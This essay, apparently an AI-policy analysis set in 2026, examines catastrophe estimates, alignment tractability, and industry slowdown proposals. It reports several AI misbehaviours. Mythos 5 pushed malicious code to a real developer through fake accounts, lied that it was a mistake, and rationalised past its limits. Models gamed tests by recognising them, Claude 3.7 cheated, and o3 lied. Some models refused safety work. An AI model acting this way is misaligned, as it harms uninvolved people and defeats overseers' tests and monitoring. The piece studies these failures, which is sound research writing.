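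Some of the work may not speed up at all. A 2025 essay, *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the last, and whether it requires "extreme philosophical competence". A million copies of an AI can run experiments in parallel, but they can't start a step that depends on an unfinished one. AI that thinks much faster than people do could shorten the wait, if people don't have to check every step themselves.

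The forecasters at the AI Futures Project are not persuaded that alignment can be worked out this way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the field is more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' "nebulous plans" for using AI to speed up safety research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

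Greenblatt calls automated alignment research the main hope of the companies that take these difficulties seriously, but it isn't one of the four remedies in Amodei's January essay. Amodei comes closer to it in November, when he says well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that someone builds carelessly or uses maliciously. But defending against a dangerous AI is different from working out how to align a stronger one. If he is counting on AI to do most of the alignment research, his 25 percent estimate depends on an assumption he has hardly argued for in these essays.

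### Where the other companies differ

Hassabis also thinks alignment is tractable, but only if researchers have enough time and space. In January Amodei's optimism did not depend on much extra time, and he described substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable". By September he had moved closer to Hassabis's view. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wanted an extra year or two to study them. The two now largely agree that experiments can solve the problem and that companies may not have time to finish them.

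At OpenAI, Altman has mostly expressed general trust in researchers. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said much more about the research and is less confident than Amodei. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), he recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He thinks both main ways to teach a model good conduct break down, according to *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a detailed account of the essay on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

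One way to align a model is to reward good behaviour during training. This works well in the situations that training covers but is unreliable elsewhere. Pachocki's example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but readily broke other principles. The other way is to try to keep the model close to the idea of goodness it has already absorbed from human writing. Pachocki says this fails when developers train a broadly decent model hard enough on difficult problems, because the model learns "motivated reasoning", finding justifications for whatever helps it succeed.

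This second method is close to the one Amodei relies on. He writes that training at the level of character and identity is "surprisingly powerful and generalizes well", though he admits that nobody can be sure it will hold. He and Pachocki both think a model can get a good character from human writing, but they disagree about how much of that character would survive very intensive training. Experiments on existing models can test this, which counts in favour of Amodei's general approach even if Pachocki turns out to be right about how much survives.

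Pachocki is also worried about how well models can be inspected. OpenAI has relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company rewards the final result and avoids judging the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to disguise bad intentions there. 华尔街见闻 reports that OpenAI has gradually become less able to rely on this method since its Astra model. Pachocki adds that there is no satisfactory theory of how AI generalises from its training, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from stronger AI. If so, they will have to build and trust a stronger AI before they have the theory they need to judge whether it is trustworthy.

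OpenAI has put considerable resources into both methods, and Pachocki says that Astra is clearly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But both methods have known weaknesses, and he hopes that AI will help find something better, whereas Amodei has a favoured method and wants to perfect it.

### Does Amodei argue for tractability or assert it?

Mowshowitz (December 2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei keeps saying AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't argue for this "so much as assert it". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

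The complaint is a little unfair to the January essay, which gives reasons for optimism about current methods. Others at Anthropic have given more reasons. Leike, who now works there, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that nobody could have been sure in advance that alignment would survive the huge expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Pessimists had predicted that such training would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own. The early results were worrying, because Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 often lied. But Leike thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

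An Anthropic employee who similarly judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned" still titled an essay, first written for colleagues, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Leike himself told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". In the same article, Greenblatt says the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Even people with very different estimates thus agree that work on alignment can reduce the danger, though they disagree about how much work it will take and whether anyone will do it in time.

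Mowshowitz's complaint is stronger for systems far beyond current ones. On those, Amodei says he believes people can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind. That promise helps only to the extent that Anthropic can notice it was wrong.

Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should always act as though alignment might be extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei said that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The statements don't quite conflict, because the first is about Anthropic's own caution and the second is mainly about laws that would bind everybody. But if a model passed every test, Amodei would have no new evidence of danger to justify stricter laws,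 while Anthropic would still have reason for caution under the 2023 standard, because a capable model that was hiding its intentions would pass too.

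## What do the safety findings of 2025 and 2026 show?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is the company's most detailed attempt to judge whether a dangerous model could be passing its tests. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, the strongest being Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in these models as "low".

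Anthropic had previously been more confident. In February it rated the risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) had called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible".

For these ratings, Anthropic assessed whether a model it already had, working inside a company or government with wide access to its systems, might tamper with those systems in a way that led to disaster later, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. A "low" rating for this risk is compatible with almost any p(doom) for AGI.

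### A low risk because the models are weak

Anthropic's argument has eight parts, and most of them depend on the first, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. Anthropic has seen no severe, pervasive misalignment in its models, and it treats this as evidence that none exists. This inference is sound only if a severely misaligned model would have failed to hide its misalignment.

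Anthropic lists the ways this could be wrong. Its models might be better at concealment, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly as models grow. The continuity assumption would then fail, and good results from July would be weak evidence about the next model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public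 version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were well placed to find flaws in its argument but not to find out how the models would behave. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of attempting something catastrophic if it had the opportunity, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding if it tried. The risk is then one in 10,000, which is low. If an AGI has the same 10 percent chance of trying but a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the risk is 5 percent. The AGI is no worse aligned than the first model, but it is capable enough to do the damage. Arguing from a low risk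 today to a low risk from AGI therefore requires evidence about the chance of trying, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

AI capabilities are also becoming less limited. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can do AI research had "saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much better access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

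Some of the failures that Anthropic disclosed were unrelated to how capable its models are. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the document. Amodei's 25 percent estimate seems to cover misuse as well as misalignment, and better alignment research won't prevent this kind of filtering failure.

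### What Mythos 5 did in a British test

Ten days after the period covered by the risk report ended, Mythos 5 began behaving worse than a reader of Anthropic's argument would have expected. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. It had given them internet access and turned off the safeguards that come with the public products to see their full abilities.

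Willison quotes the institute's technical report, which counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, as having affected real people and organisations.

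In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve its task by permitted means. It guessed, without properly checking, that the target network used software from a small public project, and it submitted malicious code to that project, whose maintainer was a real developer with no connection to the test. It created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. When an outsider noticed that the code was malicious, the model claimed it was an honest mistake and tried again. It stopped only when the run reached its maximum length. Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

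The test conditions were unusual, and the testers were partly to blame because some tasks contained mistakes, as in the attack on Hugging Face that same month. When the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, Mythos 5 still attacked it in seven of ten runs. Customers would not have used this version of the model. But Mythos 5 also lied to a stranger at length, whereas OpenAI's agents had at least followed a rule against manipulating people.

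### Attacking someone it said was real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona" who was part of the exercise. If it really believed this, clearer instructions might be enough to fix the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did by replaying the incident at UK AISI without internet access.

A model working on a long task periodically summarizes what it has done, then continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and made versions with 0 to 16 added clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran each version 25 times and observed what the model did next. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

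After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it continued attacking anyway. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in every run. It mostly stopped only when the investigators added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 could work out the truth when asked, but its conclusions had little influence on what it did, so an honest mistake doesn't explain its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to answering questions and poorly to long, difficult tasks. They found a similar gap in five of the six other models they compared, though in three of those five it nearly vanished when they asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether an attack would do harm.

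The investigators also identified 15 bad arguments that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent it treated the date as suspicious because it was 2026, which was the correct year. All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas careless reasoning would sometimes have erred the other way. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so a lack of capability doesn't explain them well either.

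The investigators call this "motivated reasoning", the term OpenAI's Pachocki uses for what intensive training does to a decent model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named it as one of two alignment problems behind the company's recent incidents. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The likely cause of motivated reasoning is that training rewards finished tasks. A model that rationalizes its way past obstacles finishes more tasks, so training may strengthen that habit. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that their evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know in detail how Anthropic trained the model.

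The result partly supports Amodei's argument and partly supports his critics'. Nothing in it suggests that Mythos 5 was seeking power or following a secret plan, and the investigators think it was trying to complete its assignment. That fits his view that models have odd, specific flaws better than it fits the older idea of a machine with a single overriding goal. But his critics expect training on long tasks to produce models that pursue results relentlessly, and Mythos 5 kept pursuing a test score despite 16 reasons to stop.

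Companies rely heavily on reading what a model writes to itself before it acts, but this monitoring can fail when a model has convinced itself that its victim is imaginary, because it then writes nothing incriminating. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents for this reason. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed in August that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading "quite a lot", which OpenAI tries to avoid. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought Anthropic's risk report was moderately positive news overall.

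Anthropic published its August rating before it had studied the transcripts of the British incident. It assumed in the rating that a model which repeatedly tried to do harm would probably be caught, and that assumption looks weaker now.

### Better behaviour or better guessing?

UK AISI next investigated whether Mythos 5 was an outlier. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them two to five times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of that, they examined its reasoning to see why.

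| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
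| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Anthropic rows contain the best evidence from 2026 that alignment is tractable. The rate fell from 60 percent in Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent in Mythos 5.1, within months. The reasons also changed, from "this won't work" to "this is wrong". XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the explanation. If Anthropic did find a serious flaw and train it out of the next model, that is how Amodei says alignment should go.

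UK AISI could not rule out another explanation. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised that possibility far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack.

Suppose a model attacks 60 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2 percent of runs, testers will see it attack in about 59 percent. If the next model is just as dangerous but suspects a test in 99 percent of runs, testers will see attacks in only 0.6 percent, and the developer will appear to have nearly solved the problem. The new model could still attack 60 percent of the time in real use.

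This is an extreme case, and the truth about Anthropic's newer models is probably a mixture. A model can be good at spotting tests and still behave well everywhere, and it would produce the same zeros, so the zeros don't show which kind of model it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar complaint about the alignment scores that companies publish, because it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

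In OpenAI's rows, the rate of attempted attacks rises as the models become more capable, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent and then 32 percent. GPT-5.5 made no attempts mostly because it ran into practical difficulties, so its perfect score reflects limited ability more than good values. As METR also noted about Anthropic's July models, an obstacle that protects people from a weak model may not protect them from its successor.

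The 32 percent figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. It may have done things in a simulation that it wouldn't do in a real environment. Pachocki's claim that Astra is clearly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be right despite the attacks reported in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). But the attacks were outside Astra's instructions whether or not the environment was real. A model can also be mistaken about whether its environment is real, as Mythos 5 was when it wrote that its victim was fake.

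In an earlier British study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and confirmed no attempts to sabotage safety research. Two of the Anthropic models often refused to take part in the safety work, which is a problem for anyone hoping that AI will soon do most of it. The absence of confirmed sabotage is reassuring, but only about these models, all weaker than Mythos 5, in the situations the testers thought to try.

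### Can researchers look inside instead?

One way round a model that recognises tests is to examine its workings, as Amodei's watchmaker does.

A language model consists largely of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number and passes it on. Researchers would like to say what each neuron is for, but the standard view has been that they mostly can't, because a neuron responds to unrelated things, perhaps legal language in one text and the colour green in another. Anthropic's "features" are an attempt to find units that are easier to interpret, but they add a layer of approximation between the researcher and the model.

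Even a complete dictionary of a model's neurons would leave researchers far from understanding its intentions. Safety researchers most need to know whether a model would attack if it believed nobody was watching, and that depends on many neurons acting together over hours of work. Gaps in the dictionary would matter too. If researchers could explain 90% of the neurons in a model with a million of them, 100,000 would remain unexplained, and harmful behavior could easily depend on those.

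### Could AI do the alignment research yet?

AI might finish this work in time if people can't. The July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, so AI may soon be able to do much of the work. But researchers also have to judge whether a result is good, and the British replay gives a reason to doubt AI's judgement.

Mythos 5's bad arguments all favoured the conclusion that let it continue its task. An AI with the same habit, asked whether a new alignment method works, might wrongly convince itself that it does, without trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research mostly has no equivalent of the proof checker that would catch such a mistake in mathematics.

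AI in 2026 may therefore be able to do a great deal of research work while remaining a poor judge of whether it has succeeded. But Järviniemi and colleagues studied only hacking challenges, and they don't know how far their findings extend to other kinds of work.

### What follows for the risk if AGI arrives

These results should move a moderate estimate of conditional risk less than either side might hope. Take someone who starts at 25 percent and learns that misconduct has fallen sharply in newer models. Suppose such a fall was 90 percent likely if AGI is going to turn out well, and 70 percent likely if it isn't, since the models may then be learning to spot tests. The estimate drops to about 21 percent. If models couldn't recognise tests, the same fall might have been only 20 percent likely in the bad case, and the estimate would drop to about 7 percent. These numbers are made up, but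 test recognition does remove most of the evidential value of the good results in the table above.

In the British replay, by contrast, Mythos 5 understood that an action was harmful, but this made almost no difference to whether it took it until someone added an explicit prohibition. Before 2026 it was reasonable to hope that such understanding would make a model less likely to do harm. Anyone who relied on that hope should now be more worried, perhaps by about as much as the improvement in later models is reassuring.

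The findings are therefore consistent with an estimate of 25 percent, and also with Greenblatt's 40 percent. They are much harder to reconcile with estimates near 1 or 99 percent. The strongest models of 2026 deceived and attacked strangers over a test score, which someone at 1 percent has to explain. An estimate of 99 percent has to account for why these failures have so far been clumsy and limited to the task in hand, with no sign that the models were pursuing a lasting goal.

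Other results would have moved the figure much more. It should have fallen sharply if the newer Anthropic models had behaved just as well in situations they took for ordinary work, or if researchers had found Mythos 5's motivated reasoning by looking inside the model before it attacked anyone. It should also have fallen if METR had concluded that the July models were safe because of their training and would have been safe even if they were stronger. A single confirmed case of a model secretly sabotaging safety research for its own reasons would have been worse news than all 19 actions in the British test. UK AISI looked for such sabotage in four models and didn't find it, but Cotra doubts that anyone yet has a reliable way to detect it.

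## Can the companies slow development when they need to?

Extra time before the next model is very valuable as long as testers can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that detects that it is being tested. A company can gain that time only by delaying its own work. In January 2026 Amodei thought substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". By the end of November he had delayed the training of Anthropic's next model and was asking for a law that would slow his competitors too.

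### How the leaders came to ask for a slowdown

In January, Amodei wanted only limited rules until the evidence of danger was stronger, because laws can destroy economic value and coerce skeptics who may be right about the risks.

Anthropic's public position changed in June. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let governments and leading developers jointly slow or temporarily pause work on frontier AI, the most capable models in existence (Quartz, 2026). Their main worry was recursive self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code in Anthropic's systems, and noted that the proposal gave few specifics. The proposal offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles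 as a loose model. Within a week, Amodei was arguing that governments should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He worried that policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories didn't ask anyone to do this yet. They said the world lacked the necessary technical and governance tools, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Amodei signed, as did several other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to Mowshowitz's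 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the text, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that the industry would fund but not govern, modelled partly on FINRA, a private regulator of the American securities industry. Developers would give the body their frontier models to test before release, according to saanyaojha's *Please Look Up*.

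In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote more bluntly that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later, on 12 September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little economic damage, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

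Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Hassabis was the most guarded, writing that the direction was right but "the details need working through". Altman said that AI would still progress rapidly but should progress more slowly than it could, and that slowing down would be well worth it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026).

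Amodei changed his mind only about slowing AI development, which he had considered untenable and came to consider necessary. This was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes it can be built safely. He can fairly claim to have followed his own January rule, since he cited the attack on Hugging Face and the sudden acceleration of AI research as new evidence for the change.

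### What the change does to the 25 percent

In January, Amodei thought nobody could bring about a slowdown, so the prospect of one can't have contributed much to his optimism. His optimism had to come mainly from his belief that researchers could work out alignment by experiment in the time they had. By September he thought that investing in safety was not enough by itself and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. If he still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, that estimate now depends partly on what he expects OpenAI, Congress and the Chinese government to do.

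To see how much he could be betting on a slowdown, suppose he thinks catastrophe is 15 percent likely if the industry slows down enough and 40 percent likely if it doesn't, though he has published no such breakdown. His overall estimate would then be 25 percent only if he thought an adequate slowdown was 60 percent likely.

Because he runs Anthropic, Amodei has unusually good information about how alignment research is going, but he knows much less about whether legislators will pass a law or a rival will keep a promise. His estimate now depends more on what legislators and rivals do, so it deserves less deference than it did when it depended mostly on the research.

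### Why no company wants to go first

The petition's signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. The table below shows a version in which companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The points are invented and combine everything a company cares about, including profit, influence and not causing a catastrophe.

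| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together than race each other. But if B slows down, A gets 4 points by racing instead of 3 by slowing down, and if B races, A gets 1 point by racing instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each.

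A law can change this. If the government imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any company that races, the table becomes:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Each company now does better by slowing down, whatever the other does, so neither is penalized. This works only if regulators catch more than half of the companies that race. If they caught a quarter, a company that raced would gain one point and lose an average of only half a point to penalties.

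Verification can also help without a law, because it lets each company slow down on condition that the other does. Suppose the two companies face the choice in the first table every three months for a year. If both slow down every time, each earns 12 points. A company that secretly races earns 4 points a quarter until its rival finds out and starts racing too, and 1 point a quarter after that. It ends the year with 7 points if the rival finds out after one quarter, 10 after two and 13 after three. Cheating therefore earns more than honesty unless the rival discovers it within about six months.

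The risk of being caught quickly may not deter a company from breaking an agreement to slow down if a few months of cheating could give it a permanent lead. With that lead, it would have little reason to care that its rival had started racing again. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead more plausible, which is a good reason to prefer rules that can stop a training run before it starts.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks whether coordination is really so hard for Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, since there are only four of them and they all say that AI poses an enormous risk. The first table assumes that racing while a rival slows is worth 4 points, more than slowing together. But a chief executive who thinks the winner might die along with everyone else could reasonably give that outcome 2 points. Then the best response to a rival that slows is to slow as well,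 and each company needs only to be sure that the other will slow.

Anthropic has implied that it sees things this way. Lawfare quotes it as saying that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A company with the preferences in the first table would instead use the others' pause to get ahead. If Anthropic means what it wrote and its rivals have the same preferences, good verification might be enough to get them all to slow down or pause. But a single serious developer with different preferences would spoil the arrangement, and Zuckerberg may be one.

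### Evaluators with desks and badges

Amodei's September plan begins with verification. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI made the same commitment within days.

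Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that such evaluators can restrain the company they work in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also sees a problem with pay, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work at Anthropic, while well-paid ones would probably depend on funders with a stake in the company. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop an enormous fraud.

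METR has so far behaved better than this comparison suggests. Its October review criticized Anthropic, which still let METR publish it. But METR had no power to stop a training run, and Karpf quotes another critic who complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

By November, Amodei was proposing much of what Karpf wanted. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he called for mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both releases and internal training. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei also said that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Karpf's objection still applies to current evaluators, whose access depends on the companies' goodwill.

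Companies can also support regulation in public while lobbying against it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it wants mandatory national requirements, including common rules for independent assessment, and continues to support state laws that strengthen AI safety. OpenAI can consistently hold those positions while opposing particular state bills, but those bills are the rules it would face soonest.

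### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Next, Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. A joint slowdown may be illegal in the United States, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Such agreements usually hurt customers.

The uncertainty does harm even if courts would eventually allow safety agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny can deter companies from testing models together or sharing information, even when this would clearly be beneficial. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described four ways to make developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, ranging from public pressure to a legal requirement.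 It singled out antitrust law as a major obstacle.

Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever the court decides, a few public endorsements of a slowdown can be enough to get a company sued.

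Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running* (2026) reported that Altman thought they should start coordinating without waiting for legislation. But Hanley and Rao call the industry's demand for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

A law that slows every company directly would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need a private agreement. It could also come before any treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's own *AI 2040* scenario puts an international agreement first.

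The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". On 3 December the White House announced deadlines (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could make a later slowdown easier to verify, and Meta's inclusion helps, but none of these deadlines limits how fast a company can train its next model.

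### Sixty days, or fourteen

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would directly affect the speed of development. It would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would also block training or deployment above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Its most original part is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

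AI already helps build AI in many mundane ways, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might design and train its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. It is hard to say where between these extremes the danger begins. He would therefore impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the period.

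Anthropic has adopted its own wait, of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next one, and that Anthropic may extend the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of 14-day waits extremely feeble. He supposes that self-improving AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would delay the disaster by 84 days.

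Even this overstates the delay, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that all progress stops during the wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them twice as fast, they would get as much done in 14 days with the old one as in seven with the new one, so each wait would delay them by only seven days. Over six generations, the waits would add 42 days.

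By the same calculation, Amodei's proposed law could add substantially to the time available for safety work, while Anthropic's voluntary version adds only a few weeks. The law's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay each generation by 30 to 45 days, for a total of six to nine months over six generations. It would also have the most effect when it was most needed. If a new model made research only 10 percent faster, doing without it for two months would hardly matter, but if it made research five times faster, the resulting delay would be four-fifths as long as the wait.

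Häggström objects most strongly to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait alone. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This view is known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and Häggström lists Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin among its supporters. The obvious objection is that, in the payoff table, a company that slows alone gets nothing and leaves the frontier to its rival. But the table leaves out how others would react. If the world's leading AI company shut down its frontier research because it feared killing people, legislators would find the danger much harder to dismiss.

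### The lead over China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," and that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects will overtake them and threaten national security.

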